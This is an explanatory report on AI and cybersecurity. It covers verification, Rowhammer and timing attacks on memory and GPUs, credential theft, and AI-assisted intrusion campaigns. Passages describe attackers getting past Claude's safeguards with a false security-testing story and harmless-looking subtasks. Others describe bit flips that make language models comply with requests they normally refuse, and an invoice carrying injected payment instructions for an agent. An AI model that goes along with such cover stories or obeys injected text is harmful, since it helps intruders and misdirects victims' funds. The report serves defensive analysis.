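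AI can make that judgment easier by showing people the consequences of a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that breaks a program on purpose and checks whether it still passes verification. The tool made its changes at random and, depending on the function, needed an average of between 18 and about 8,000 attempts to disable IronFleet's protection against repeats. An AI that chose changes based on what the code does could probably find such gaps faster. For the distributor's file server, it might flag that the specification gives a dismissed employee access to the payroll, so that people can decide whether that is intended. Attackers who obtain the specification can look for the same gaps, but a short specification leaves them little to search.

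### The argument over "unhackable"

In online discussions of AI and security, some people describe seL4 as an operating system that is unhackable for all practical purposes. They argue that vulnerabilities are not inevitable, because people introduce every flaw in a program. A common estimate in these discussions is that about 70% of security bugs are memory errors, which safer programming languages can prevent, and that functional verification can rule out nearly all the rest. They accept that a specification can be wrong, but point out that seL4's definitions of integrity and confidentiality are short enough to review by hand, as many people have done. They regard HACMS as proof that the approach works and expect AI to make it cheaper.

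Their critics mostly support verification but think "unhackable" is too strong a claim. To justify it, developers would have to specify the correct behavior of a large, changing system with many complicated parts. Attackers could still go around whatever the developers had proved, because they aren't bound by the specification's assumptions. In a typical company, they can look for an old machine, a careless setting or a password in an unprotected file. Critics who have worked in security say that skilled human testers nearly always get full control of an organization's systems if they have enough time and few restrictions.

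The two sides are mostly talking about different things. Those who say "unhackable" usually mean the kernel, and the evidence for their claim is strong as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The critics mean the whole organization, and the bugs Fonseca found and Andronick's warnings support them. The seL4 project itself sounds more like the critics when it says that even a mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantees about the physical world. HACMS falls in between, because it protected whole vehicles, but only simple ones and only against remote attacks on software.

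The critics also make an economic argument, which doesn't depend on what can be proved. A company that verifies its product will finish later than a competitor that doesn't, and by then the competitor may have most of the customers. Buyers can't easily tell the difference, because both companies will claim excellent security. AI could shorten the delay considerably, but it could also help the competitor release unverified code faster. Verified software may therefore become much cheaper without becoming a larger share of what companies run.

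Companies could benefit without verifying everything. Some supporters of seL4 would verify the network software and drivers it still needs, but not Linux. This would provide a secure base for simple connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. These devices often stop getting security updates after a few years, so they would gain the most from software that rarely needs a patch.

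## Attacks on hardware

A hardware attack makes physical components behave differently from the simplified model of the machine that software relies on, or reads information that they leak. Programmers write for this model, and proofs about programs assume it. In the model, memory returns the last value that a program stored there, an instruction changes only what the manual says it changes, and nobody learns anything from how long a calculation takes. The physical machine consists of cells that lose electric charge and circuits that take different times to do different things. It usually behaves like the model because its makers leave safety margins.

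A short proof showed that the function controlling access to the distributor's payroll is correct. The function lets the file's owner read it, and the owner is stored in memory as an employee number, say 37, or 100101 in binary. If one bit changes and the number becomes 100001, the function will give employee 33 access to the payroll while still meeting its specification.

### Why memory rows disturb their neighbors

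A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine has to refresh every cell regularly. *FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues, 2026) gives the default interval as 64 milliseconds for DDR3 and DDR4 memory and 32 milliseconds for the newer DDR5.

DRAM stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells, which it refreshes regularly because the charge leaks. When a program reads one cell, the chip opens the whole row, and cells in the neighboring rows lose a little extra charge. This does no harm in normal use. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, which can drain a neighboring cell until its bit flips. The program never writes to the neighboring row, so the usual checks on who may write there don't prevent the attack.

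Denser memory chips are more exposed because their cells are smaller and closer together, which increases the interference between them. As an invented example, suppose a full cell holds 100 units of charge, reads as 1 while it has more than 50, and loses 20 between refreshes on its own. If each opening of a neighboring row removes another 0.01 units, the cell flips after 3,000 openings. If each opening removes 0.02 units in a denser chip, 1,500 are enough.

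Opening a row of modern memory a few thousand times can flip a bit, according to *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (Saxena, Wang and Daglis, 2024). Each opening takes roughly 50 nanoseconds, so a program could open a row about 640,000 times in 32 milliseconds. An attacker therefore has far more time than it takes to flip a bit, and protection has to come from something other than this time limit.

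### How a flipped bit changes a permission

Attackers can't choose which cells are weak, so they try to get something valuable stored in a weak one. Their usual target is the page table. The operating system divides memory into pages and uses this table to record where each program's pages are. The processor follows the table without checking whether its entries have been altered.

Suppose the attacker's program has a page at location 10, or 1010 in binary, and a bit flip changes the page table entry to 1000, which is location 8. If location 8 holds part of a page table, the program can now edit that table and give itself access to any memory on the machine, including other customers' data and the record of who is an administrator.

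Encryption keys are another target. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) describes an attack that could get past the login on another customer's virtual machine on the same computer by corrupting its login keys.

### Countermeasures since 2014

Researchers first characterized Rowhammer in 2014. Memory makers responded mainly with target row refresh, in which the chip detects rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. But the chip can track only a few rows at a time. In 2020 the TRRespass attack overwhelmed the tracker by hammering many rows at once. Two years later Blacksmith hammered the rows next to its target more often than the decoy rows, and produced up to 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which every DDR4 chip tested was vulnerable.

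Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered DDR5's trackers in *Phoenix* and found some blind spots, though considerably fewer than in DDR4. Their attack flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, made between 2021 and 2024, and took over a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack. The researchers recommend this because, as they told The Hacker News, memory already in use "cannot be updated" and will stay vulnerable for years.

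A more thorough fix is to count how often every row is opened instead of only sampling. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls this method reliable and says the industry has approved it as a standard, but current DDR5 systems don't support it.

Meanwhile, attackers moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which run most AI models and have their own memory. The first such attack, GPUHammer, flipped only about two bits in each bank, or section, of memory on an Nvidia A6000, but this was enough to damage an AI model's accuracy. Nvidia advised customers to switch on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few extra bits with each block of data so that the GPU can correct one wrong bit and detect two. In 2026, three teams independently extended these attacks from the GPU's memory to the whole computer, according to TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed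 into GPUs and threaten full system control*. One of the attacks, GeForge, opened a command window with unrestricted privileges on the host machine (Schneier, 2026, *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*).

ECC was the recommended defense for about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) then applied Blacksmith's method to GPUs and got between 500 and 23,500 times as many flips as earlier GPU attacks. ECC fails when several flips land in the same block. If n flips fall at random among m blocks, about n²/2m blocks get two, so double flips increase with the square of the number of flips. On the most vulnerable GPU, an A5000, the attack produced about 94,000 flips across roughly 16.8 million blocks of 16 bytes, for which the formula predicts about 265 double flips. It actually produced 306, along with two triple flips that ECC would not even have detected.

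With ECC enabled, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error per hour of hammering. Each error forces a restart, and at 20 minutes per restart the machine would be down for more than five hours a day. The researchers also used such errors to take over the host computer. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, points out that Nvidia had spent a year telling people that ECC was the solution.

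The attack produced no bit flips on the newer GPUs that Lin and colleagues tested, or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in most data-center AI chips. If someone finds a way to flip bits in those GPUs, the damage could go beyond stolen data. Lin and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, which used at most 25 chosen flips to make language models comply with requests they normally refuse.

### Timing, speculation and secure enclaves

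The best-known timing attacks exploit speculative execution. A processor's next step often depends on a check it hasn't finished. To save time, it predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, so the program behaves exactly as the processor's manual describes.

When a processor guesses wrong about what a program will do next, it doesn't undo everything it did on that guess. Suppose a program checks whether a request stays within one customer's part of memory. The processor guesses that it does, reads a byte belonging to another customer, and uses that byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to load next. The check then fails and the processor throws the byte away, but the contents of the chosen place are still in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Reading that place again is slightly faster than reading the other 255,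 so an attacker who times all 256 reads learns the byte.

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, published in 2018, exploit the way processors save time by guessing ahead and running instructions before the relevant checks finish. Jattke's *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations* groups them with Rowhammer as attacks that are practical and hard to fix on machines already in use. Software can tell the processor to wait at sensitive checks, and cloud providers can avoid running two customers on the same processor core, but both defenses reduce speed. GPUs leak data in similar ways, and Lin and colleagues list the parameters of AI models among the secrets researchers have recovered.

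Secure enclaves are meant to protect a program even from the owner of the computer it runs on. The processor encrypts the program's memory and proves to a remote customer that it is running the right software. But encryption alone doesn't stop Rowhammer, because encrypted data with a flipped bit still decrypts, only to a different value. Google considers memory encryption no valuable defense against Rowhammer unless the processor also checks that nobody has altered the data.

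Enclaves are even weaker against attackers with physical access. In 2025, academic teams broke enclaves on Intel and AMD processors with inexpensive interposers, devices that sit between the processor and its memory. Both companies responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks. The distributor bought its enclave to avoid trusting its cloud provider's staff, but it would still have to trust those with physical access to the hardware.

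### Tampering before delivery

A chip may pass through a design firm, a factory, an assembly plant and several warehouses before it reaches a customer. Anyone who can alter it along the way could add a hidden function, such as a small circuit that stays idle until it receives a particular sequence of data and then grants administrator rights. Ordinary tests are unlikely to produce that sequence. Inspecting a chip under a microscope can destroy it, and the result reveals little about other chips in the same batch. Altering firmware is easier because an attacker who intercepts a parcel in transit may need only a few minutes.

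Buyers can compare samples with the original design, check that firmware carries the maker's digital signature, and buy from more than one supplier. These measures help little if the original design is compromised. Tampering of this kind suits a government better than the three criminals who attacked the distributor, because the attacker needs access to a factory or warehouse and may have to wait years for a result. But one success could give the attacker access to every machine that contains the part.

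### What a Rowhammer attack needs

A 2022 exchange raised the question of how much hardware attacks matter when attackers are very capable. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) imagined an internet that had become "way more secure" as part of a defense against rogue AI to which many institutions contributed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether Critch meant that AI systems with superhuman security skills had rewritten everything to be formally unhackable, even allowing for Rowhammer.

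The commenter anonymousaisafety, who had worked on hardware and software systems, objected to citing Rowhammer as proof that security is hopeless. The commenter argued that a Rowhammer attack works only under several conditions, and that nobody had used one outside a laboratory in the eight years since Rowhammer was discovered. Later results make it possible to test each condition.

**An attacker who can try a thousand machines doesn't need to know the exact hardware of any one of them in advance.** Heckel and colleagues gave volunteers tools that automatically worked out each machine's memory layout. Of the 1,006 datasets returned, 126 (12.5%) showed bit flips. The layout programs failed, crashed or ran out of time in most cases, so knowing the hardware still helps a great deal. The volunteers also weren't a random sample, and a bit flip alone isn't a break-in.

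**The attacker must still know the software and which bit to flip.** But the software is usually one of a few common operating systems. Lin and colleagues found suitable bits by testing the target GPU for about four days. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors they found, 26 were in usable locations.

**The target must run the attacker's code.** The Phoenix and GPUThor attacks also required this. Nethammer flips bits using network traffic alone, but it can't control where they flip, and a limit on incoming traffic defeats it. The requirement protects a machine that runs only its owner's programs, but not a cloud provider, whose business is running other people's code. An intruder with ordinary rights on a machine can also run code there, and could use Rowhammer to gain administrator rights instead of searching for a password.

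**The attacker needs uninterrupted time.** The commenter gave a range of minutes to days, and the results from Phoenix and GPUThor are consistent with it. Phoenix needed 109 seconds on one system, and GPUThor needed four days of preparation followed by less than two minutes for the attack itself.

**The attack requires a target that doesn't repair its memory quickly.** Some systems regularly read through their memory and correct errors before they accumulate, which engineers call scrubbing. ECC alone is no longer enough to protect the GPUs that Lin and colleagues attacked. Scrubbing would have to be very fast to help, because two flips can occur within one refresh interval. The commenter thought such fast scrubbing was feasible for embedded processors with little memory, and the later attacks don't contradict this.

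**The attack works only if the target has no duplicate hardware.** The commenter's example of duplicate hardware is three computers that compare their results and outvote a faulty one. Neither Phoenix nor GPUThor attacked such a system.

**The target must not crash.** This condition has weakened the most. When an Nvidia GPU detects an uncorrectable error, it takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the running program. Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond to gain administrator rights on a host without a common memory protection, and they kept those rights after the GPU program crashed. One set of three bit flips caused no crash, and they used it to gain administrator rights even with that protection on.

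The commenter's list is therefore still a good guide to which machines are at risk, but it is less reassuring about cloud computers and shared workstations than it was in 2022.

The claim that nobody has used Rowhammer in a real attack also seems to hold, but it is less certain than "0 attacks in the wild" suggests. Sims wrote in 2026, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that there were no reports of real use, and no public case has turned up since. A successful attack might leave little trace, and a failed one looks like faulty memory. The commenter acknowledged that unknown attacks were possible.

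The commenter attributes the lack of attacks to criminals having easier methods, such as leaving infected USB drives for people to find. But if AI helps defenders remove most software flaws, attacking hardware may become the easiest method left. A lack of attacks also does not reliably show that an effect is useless to attackers. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* lists random bit flips among several faults that many specialists thought attackers could not exploit, until somebody did.

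### Machines that tolerate a flipped bit

Engineers have a partial answer to Yudkowsky's question, because they already build computers for satellites and other places where radiation routinely flips bits. One method is to have three computers do the same work and vote on the result. If an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a particular flip at a particular moment, and the computers fail independently, the chance that at least two of them suffer the same flip is about three in a million. The attacker then needs far more attempts, and a flip in only one computer can be detected because the other two outvote it. But three identical computers also share every software flaw and any hidden circuit added at the factory, so voting protects much better against physical accidents than against design mistakes.

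The commenter also suggests keeping a machine's code in memory that nothing on the machine can rewrite, and preventing the machine from running any other code. An attacker then has no way to start hammering, but nobody can patch the machine remotely. That may be acceptable for a device with one simple job, but not for the distributor's login gateway.

A participant in the discussion asked about the hard case of a system that monitors for rogue AI and so must read whatever an attacker sends. The commenter proposed dividing the reading among many machines, which an attacker may well compromise, and letting each report only through a simple, separate device that can send one fixed form of alert. An attacker who compromises a reading machine can send false alerts or suppress true ones, but can't use it to reach the central computer. The participant replied that such a monitor would need frequent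 updates as AI changed, and that an attacker could target the people who write them.

On ordinary servers, an operating system can defend against Rowhammer by keeping different users' data physically apart, since the attack affects only nearby rows of memory. An early design, ZebRAM, left every second row empty and so lost half the memory. Researchers later showed that bit flips can occur two rows away, which would raise the loss to 67%. Siloz instead gives each customer a large, electrically separate region, but customers who need little memory leave most of theirs unused. Citadel, by Saxena and colleagues, reserves memory in groups of 16 rows, two of which stay empty, and puts small programs in a separate area striped with empty rows. On their test server, it lost 7.4% of the memory on average and did not reduce speed. It is one of the few countermeasures that don't require new chips.

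These designs try to prevent harmful bit flips, but a program can also be written to survive them. Researchers can extend the formal semantics, which describes mathematically what each instruction does, with a rule that allows a bit to change at any time. A proof then has to show that the program stays secure whichever bit changes. The rule still has to match what real memory does for the proof to apply to it. Dullien mentions earlier work on a small programming language that computes correctly despite hardware faults, and goes further by letting an intelligent attacker choose the fault.

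Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The attacker may stop the program at any moment, flip any one bit of memory outside a few protected cells, and let the program continue, which is far more control than Rowhammer gives.

Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the password-secret pairs in linked lists, where each entry contains a pointer, the address of the next entry. By flipping one bit in a pointer, the attacker makes the program read one memory cell too far. The program then treats a secret that the attacker stored earlier as a password. When it deletes this false entry, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number as the password and receives the victim's secret.

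The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning each time. Its memory contains only passwords and secrets, so there are no pointers to corrupt. An attacker who flips a bit in a known password could have replaced that password through ordinary requests, and one who flips a bit in an unknown password still doesn't know it. Dullien proves that an attacker without the bit flip can achieve anything an attacker with it can, using at most 10,000 extra requests. There are about 4.3 billion possible passwords, so those requests raise the chance of guessing the right one by at most about one in 430,000.

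The two programs do the same job, and a conventional proof could show that both are correct. The difference between them appears only in a model that includes the flip. The safe version does more work, searching up to 5,000 pairs for every request. The result also covers only one flip in a tiny program, while GPUThor produced tens of thousands per gigabyte, and real software contains many pointers. AI might make it practical to rewrite the small, critical parts of larger systems in this way, but Dullien leaves open which data structures can resist which kinds of corruption, and with how much overhead.

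### New effects and old chips

A maker can send out a software patch within days, but a flaw in a memory chip often lasts as long as the chip. Suppose somebody discovers a new attack every two years, each attack works on all existing machines, and companies replace their machines every six years. The average machine is then three years old and vulnerable to one or two attacks discovered since it was made. If smarter attackers doubled the rate of discovery, it would be vulnerable to three. Machines in schools and small hospitals whose budgets make them replace equipment less often would also be vulnerable to more attacks.

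The record since 2014 shows that attacks can improve quickly even when the hardware doesn't change. GPUHammer produced two bit flips per bank on the A6000, and GPUThor produced 14,311 on the same model. Lin and colleagues told Nvidia what they had found in April 2026, nearly four months before publication, which is enough time to prepare a security notice but not to replace the GPUs. Researchers also keep finding new effects. In RowPress, the attacker keeps a memory row open for longer instead of opening it more often. ColumnDisturb acts along columns, so leaving rows empty may not protect against it.

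Other evidence favors the defenders. Each generation of memory has forced attackers to do more work, and counting how often each row is opened would remove the blind spots that every attack on the trackers has relied on. Researchers also have to test real chips, which limits how much intelligence alone can speed them up. Even a brilliant attacker may need four days of hammering to find the weak cells in one GPU. AI could still automate much tedious work, such as repairing the layout programs that failed on most of Heckel's machines, and help chip designers look for new effects before production.

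Academic researchers, not AI systems, developed the Rowhammer attacks described here, so the attacks are weak evidence of how fast AI would find new ones. It is also unclear whether chip physics is a rich domain, meaning one with too many possible actions to search and no known hard limits, or whether a few more countermeasures would stop nearly every attack that matters. It therefore remains unsettled whether smarter attackers will find new physical effects faster than companies replace their chips.

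## Stolen credentials and deceived users

Suppose the laboratory supply distributor's software and hardware had no flaws left. The three criminals could still read the payroll by logging in as someone with permission to read it. The function that guards the payroll is provably correct, but it relies on the login system to identify the user, and the login system checks only for the right password. If the criminals enter the finance director's password, both programs work exactly as specified.

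A program only receives data, so if a thief sends the same data as the owner, the program has no basis for treating them differently. A better specification can't fix this. Defenders therefore have to make credentials harder to copy, limit what each one gives access to, or detect when someone misuses one.

### What a thief gets from a password, a session token or a signing key

A stolen password lets the thief log in as its owner until somebody changes it. It also works on any other system where the owner reused it. A second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, can still keep the thief out.

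A stolen session token gets around that check. After a successful login, the server gives the browser a long random string, and the browser sends it with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies this token can use the account without entering the password or the code. But the token usually works for only one service, and it expires.

A stolen signing key gives a thief much more access than a stolen password. Many companies have one server that issues tokens and signs them with a secret key, and their other systems accept any token with a valid signature. A thief who has the key can make a token for any of the 400 employees, including the administrators, without logging in as any of them. To stop this, the company has to replace the key and make every system reject tokens signed with the old one, because changing all 400 passwords doesn't affect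 the key.

### How many breaches begin with a login

In 2026, exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in, for the first time in the 19 years of the annual breach report by the US telecoms company Verizon, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives these shares:

| How attackers first got in | Share of breaches |
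|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% |
| Phishing (a deceptive message or page) | 16% |
| Credential abuse (such as a stolen or guessed login) | 13% |
| Pretexting (an invented story that wins someone's trust) | 6% |

The shares refer to 19,905 breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents where an unauthorized person is confirmed to have obtained data. The shares exclude breaches caused by honest mistakes or by insiders misusing their rights. Almost a hundred organizations supply the cases. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025, so its figures predate the AI models released in 2026.

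Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon changed how it counts breaches. The security company Push Security says Verizon now tracks pretexting separately, which moved some cases out of credential abuse. If Verizon counts no breach twice, phishing, credential abuse and pretexting together began 35% of breaches, slightly more than exploited flaws did. Which group is larger also depends on the industry. In manufacturing, exploited flaws began 38% of breaches, while phishing and credential abuse together began 24%. In finance, the figures were 22% and 35%.

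The security company Sophos (2026) ranks the causes the other way round. It finds that identity-related causes dominate first entry in its cases, but it counts password guessing, phishing and other uses of compromised credentials together as identity-related. Grouping Verizon's figures the same way also puts identity ahead, but only by 35% to 31%. The two companies also see different victims, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

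Counting only the first step of an attack misses credentials that attackers use later. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports credential abuse in 39% of breaches when every stage of the attack is counted. Verizon's table would list the hypothetical attack on the distributor as an exploited flaw, although the attackers used a password they found in a script to get from the gateway to the payroll.

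Removing every software flaw would therefore have blocked the first step in at most 31% of these breaches, and some of those attackers would have found another way in. Organizations are also slow to fix weak logins. Verizon found that companies' suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permission settings in their cloud accounts. The median time to fix a critical software flaw completely was 43 days. These figures come from different groups of organizations, but changing a password takes a minute, so technical difficulty doesn't explain the longer delay.

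### What AI added in three campaigns

FortiGate devices are firewalls that many companies also use to let staff connect from home. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. The attackers tried commonly reused logins on administration pages that the owners had left open to the internet with only a password to protect them. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attackers exploited no flaw in the devices.

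Each firewall's settings contained a map of the network behind it and passwords that the attackers could recover. They used the passwords to log in to the internal network, and in several organizations they copied the entire database of account credentials. That database stores passwords in scrambled form, but the attackers didn't always need to unscramble them because many Windows systems accept the scrambled form as proof of identity.

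AWS rates the attackers' own skill as low to medium. They used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and attack plans, and once gave a model a victim's full network map, with working logins, and asked how to get further in. AI gave them as much custom software as a well-staffed team would produce, but it didn't make them good at improvising. They mostly failed where the owner had patched a service or closed a connection, and they moved on to easier victims. AWS knows this because the attackers left their plans and stolen data unencrypted on a public server. More careful attackers would leave less evidence, so this case may make AI-assisted attackers look clumsier than they usually are.

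*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude to collect and exploit credentials. In one example, Claude entered a network through a software flaw, took authentication certificates from configuration files, tried the credentials it found on databases and other internal systems, and recorded which systems each one opened. In another, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, identified the most powerful accounts and created a new account for later use. The second example took Claude two to six hours and the human operator five to twenty minutes.

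A simple script could have tried every stolen credential on every system, but Claude also read the files, decided what to try next and sorted the stolen data by its value to the spies. Trying to log in can quickly show an attacker which credentials the AI invented, though each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice.

The evidence is weaker for an attack described by Dream, an Israeli company that sells security to governments. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Dream's claim that AI agents, up to eight at a time, compromised 85 government accounts in four days and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents did not need a previously unknown flaw. Some passwords could be worked out from employees' identification numbers, and a link that passed logins from one system to another did not check them again. One system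 accepted unsigned tokens, which gave the attackers much the same power over it as a stolen signing key. *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026), by the security company Tenable, adds that the agents generated variations on the employee numbers and solved the puzzles meant to block automated logins.

Guessing passwords works well against large organizations. If each of the distributor's 400 employees has a 1% chance of using a password that fits a predictable pattern, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. Locking an account after five wrong guesses does little to stop attackers who need only one or two guesses per account.

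Dream says it reconstructed the attack from 1,395 files that the agents left behind, but it declined to share the data with Reuters (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers abroad had combined AI agents with manual work to attack government agencies in July. Tenable says the ministry also confirmed the 85 accounts, but Blanchard and Satter report no such confirmation, and Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) takes the number from press coverage of Dream's research. We can therefore be fairly certain that an AI-assisted attack took place, but the claims about its size and the agents' independence depend on Dream's own account.

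If Dream is right, AI added persistence and breadth. The agents looked up other methods when something blocked them, and Tenable says they mapped 21 connected systems from one portal. A person still had to choose the target and the goal, the security researcher Cris Thomas told Reuters.

The methods in all three campaigns were familiar. That fits Verizon's finding that fewer than 2.5% of its observations of AI-assisted malware involved techniques with hardly any known precedent. Familiar methods still work on accounts with weak passwords, and AI lets attackers try them on far more accounts.

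### Following one login through a working day

An accountant at the distributor logs in with a security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop. When she registered it, a chip inside created two linked numbers: a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a public key, which the company's server keeps. Each time she logs in, the server sends a new random number. She touches the device, the chip uses the private key to sign that number together with the website's address, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

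Suppose the criminals send her a link to a perfect copy of the login page. If she used a password and a code from her phone, they could pass both to the real page within seconds. With the security key, any signature made on the false page covers the false address, so the real server rejects it even if she is completely fooled. Stealing the server's records doesn't help the criminals either, because the records contain only public keys. Sophos found that many victims still lacked a phishing-resistant login.

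At nine o'clock the server accepts the accountant's signature and sends her browser a session token valid for twelve hours. At ten she opens an infected attachment, and the malware copies the token. The criminals send the token from their own computer, and the server treats them as the accountant. Her security key doesn't prevent this because it is used only at login.

The company could make tokens expire sooner. A token stolen at a random moment has half its life left on average, which is six hours for a twelve-hour token and seven and a half minutes for a fifteen-minute one. The shorter life would stop a thief who waits until evening to use the token, but it might not stop AI agents as fast as those in the PaperCut campaign. If the laptop renews its token automatically, the malicious program can also copy each new one. The company could also tie the token to a chip in the laptop, so that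 a copy wouldn't work on another machine. The malicious program would then have to send its requests from the laptop, which it can do for as long as the laptop is on.

Criminals who can't infect the laptop may phone the help desk instead. The caller claims to be the accountant and says that she lost her security key while traveling and that salaries are due tonight. If the help desk believes the story and registers a new key, the criminals have their own hardware-bound login. This is called pretexting, and it works well by phone. Verizon found that the median success rate in 35 simulated campaigns using calls, texts and similar channels was 40% higher than for email. AI can make such calls cheap enough to try on every company in a city.

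The help desk can refuse to register a new key until the employee appears in person or her manager confirms the request through a number already on file. But if each of the 400 employees loses a key every four years, the help desk gets about 100 genuine requests a year, and each strict check may keep somebody from working for a day. Staff who have handled 100 genuine requests may well check the next one carelessly.

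A security key also does not stop its rightful owner from misusing it. The criminals could pay the accountant to help them, or get one of their own people hired. Verizon devotes a chapter to the risk from North Korean IT workers. People inside the organization caused 12% of breaches in finance and 19% in healthcare, though these figures include honest mistakes.

Least privilege, which means giving each account only the rights its holder needs, limits the damage from all of these routes. If only three of the 400 employees can open the payroll, a thief with four randomly chosen accounts has about a 3% chance of being able to open it. The protection is much weaker if the thief can choose whom to target, for example from the department heads named on the distributor's website. Some accounts also need broad rights. The FortiGate attackers went after backup servers, which often hold the credentials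 of such accounts.

Anomaly detection compares each login with the account owner's usual behavior, and its main problem is false alarms. If staff log in 8,000 times a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of those logins, it raises 80 false alarms a day, or about 1,760 in a month of 22 working days. There might be one real theft in that month, and a small security team would soon stop looking closely at the alarms. AI could investigate every alarm, which may be one of its more useful contributions to defense. It would still have trouble detecting an accountant who copies the payroll on the day she always opens it, because her login would match her usual behavior.

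Fast attackers are easier to detect when they use an account that belongs to a human. GTG-1002's activity reached several operations per second, which Anthropic calls physically impossible for a person. That speed would not be suspicious in an account used by software.

### When AI agents hold the keys

Companies increasingly give AI agents their own accounts or let them use an employee's. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes assistants such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's computer and can access files and online services. It says such tools make it harder to distinguish a trusted co-worker from an insider threat.

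Replacing human account holders with AI agents would remove some of the human weakness that Schneier blames for defense lagging behind offense. An agent has no need to reuse a password or choose one it can remember. It can also change credentials more often. IMDA, Singapore's media and communications regulator, recommends revoking and replacing access tokens and service credentials after every use. An accountant who had to log in forty times a day would look for a way around the rule, but an agent can request a new token for each task with little delay.

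The distributor would also have many more credentials to protect. If each of its 400 employees had five agents and each agent used six services, the company would have 12,000 agent credentials. If one in a thousand ended up in an exposed file, an intruder could find twelve. Hackers' own agents can leak credentials too. Tenable recounts how researchers at Palo Alto Networks identified a Chinese-speaking hacker after his badly configured AI agent exposed its whole workspace, including credentials.

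Attackers have also fooled AI agents on a large scale. The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Dream says the agents in its case used the same cover story to get past their models' safeguards. GTG-1002 had used this trick the year before, although Tenable calls it novel.

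In those cases, the attackers deceived a model they were running themselves. They could also deceive the victim's agent by putting instructions in something it reads. Suppose the distributor's agent pays invoices, and an invoice contains a line telling it to send the money to a new account. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the invoice as text in the same input, so it may follow the instruction in the invoice. If it does, the agent makes the payment with its own valid token. Because the attackers haven't stolen a credential, a hardware-bound key or a shorter-lived token would not stop the payment.

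Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A phishing message might fool a dozen of a company's employees, while a false invoice might fool every copy of its AI agent or none. Attackers who can get the same model can practice on their own copy until something works, which they can't do with a human accountant. The defender can practice too, and one correction then protects every copy, whereas employees have to be trained one by one. As with software flaws, the outcome depends on whether the defender finds the trick first, but nobody has an exact specification of what it means for an agent not to be fooled.

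*Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw agents, warns that small misunderstandings can lead to irreversible actions when an agent has broad access. Least privilege is therefore even more important for agents than for people, but many companies can't yet apply it. In Kiteworks survey data cited by Tenable, 63% of organizations could not restrict their agents to a stated purpose, and 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving one.

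The distributor could allow its invoice agent to pay only its forty regular suppliers, using account numbers that the agent can't change. A false invoice might still fool the agent, but the money would go to a supplier. The criminals would have to deceive whoever maintains the list of account numbers to redirect the money, so the distributor should think carefully before giving that job to another agent.

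## Contests between matched AI attackers and defenders

If an attacking agent and a defending agent run on the same AI model and one wins more often, the reason has to be the task, the rules or luck. Researchers have published only a few contests like this, and which side wins more often depends heavily on what the researchers count as a successful defense.

### Twenty-three matches between copies of one model

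Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had AI agents play 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking exercises. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws, and each team had 15 minutes to defend its own machine and break into the other. Each team ran two agents at once, one to defend and one to attack, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had an administrator's login to its machine, while the attacking agent got only its target's address.

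The platform gave points for both attack and defense. An attacking agent earned 100 points for copying a secret text (a flag) from an ordinary user's files, and 200 for one that only the administrator could read. A team could earn up to 200 more for keeping its machine's services running. Twelve matches ended in a draw, most often because neither team captured a flag or lost any uptime. In 10 of the other 11, the teams had captured the same flags and the team with more uptime won.

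Only one attacking agent gained full control of its target. It found a database password in a publicly downloadable file of old commands, and the same password opened a user's account. It then got administrator rights through a badly configured copy of Python.

Balassone and colleagues compared attack and defense directly by counting successes instead of points. Attacking agents got into 13 of the 46 machines (28%), while defending agents patched at least one flaw on 25 (54%). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.019), so the model seems to defend better than it attacks.

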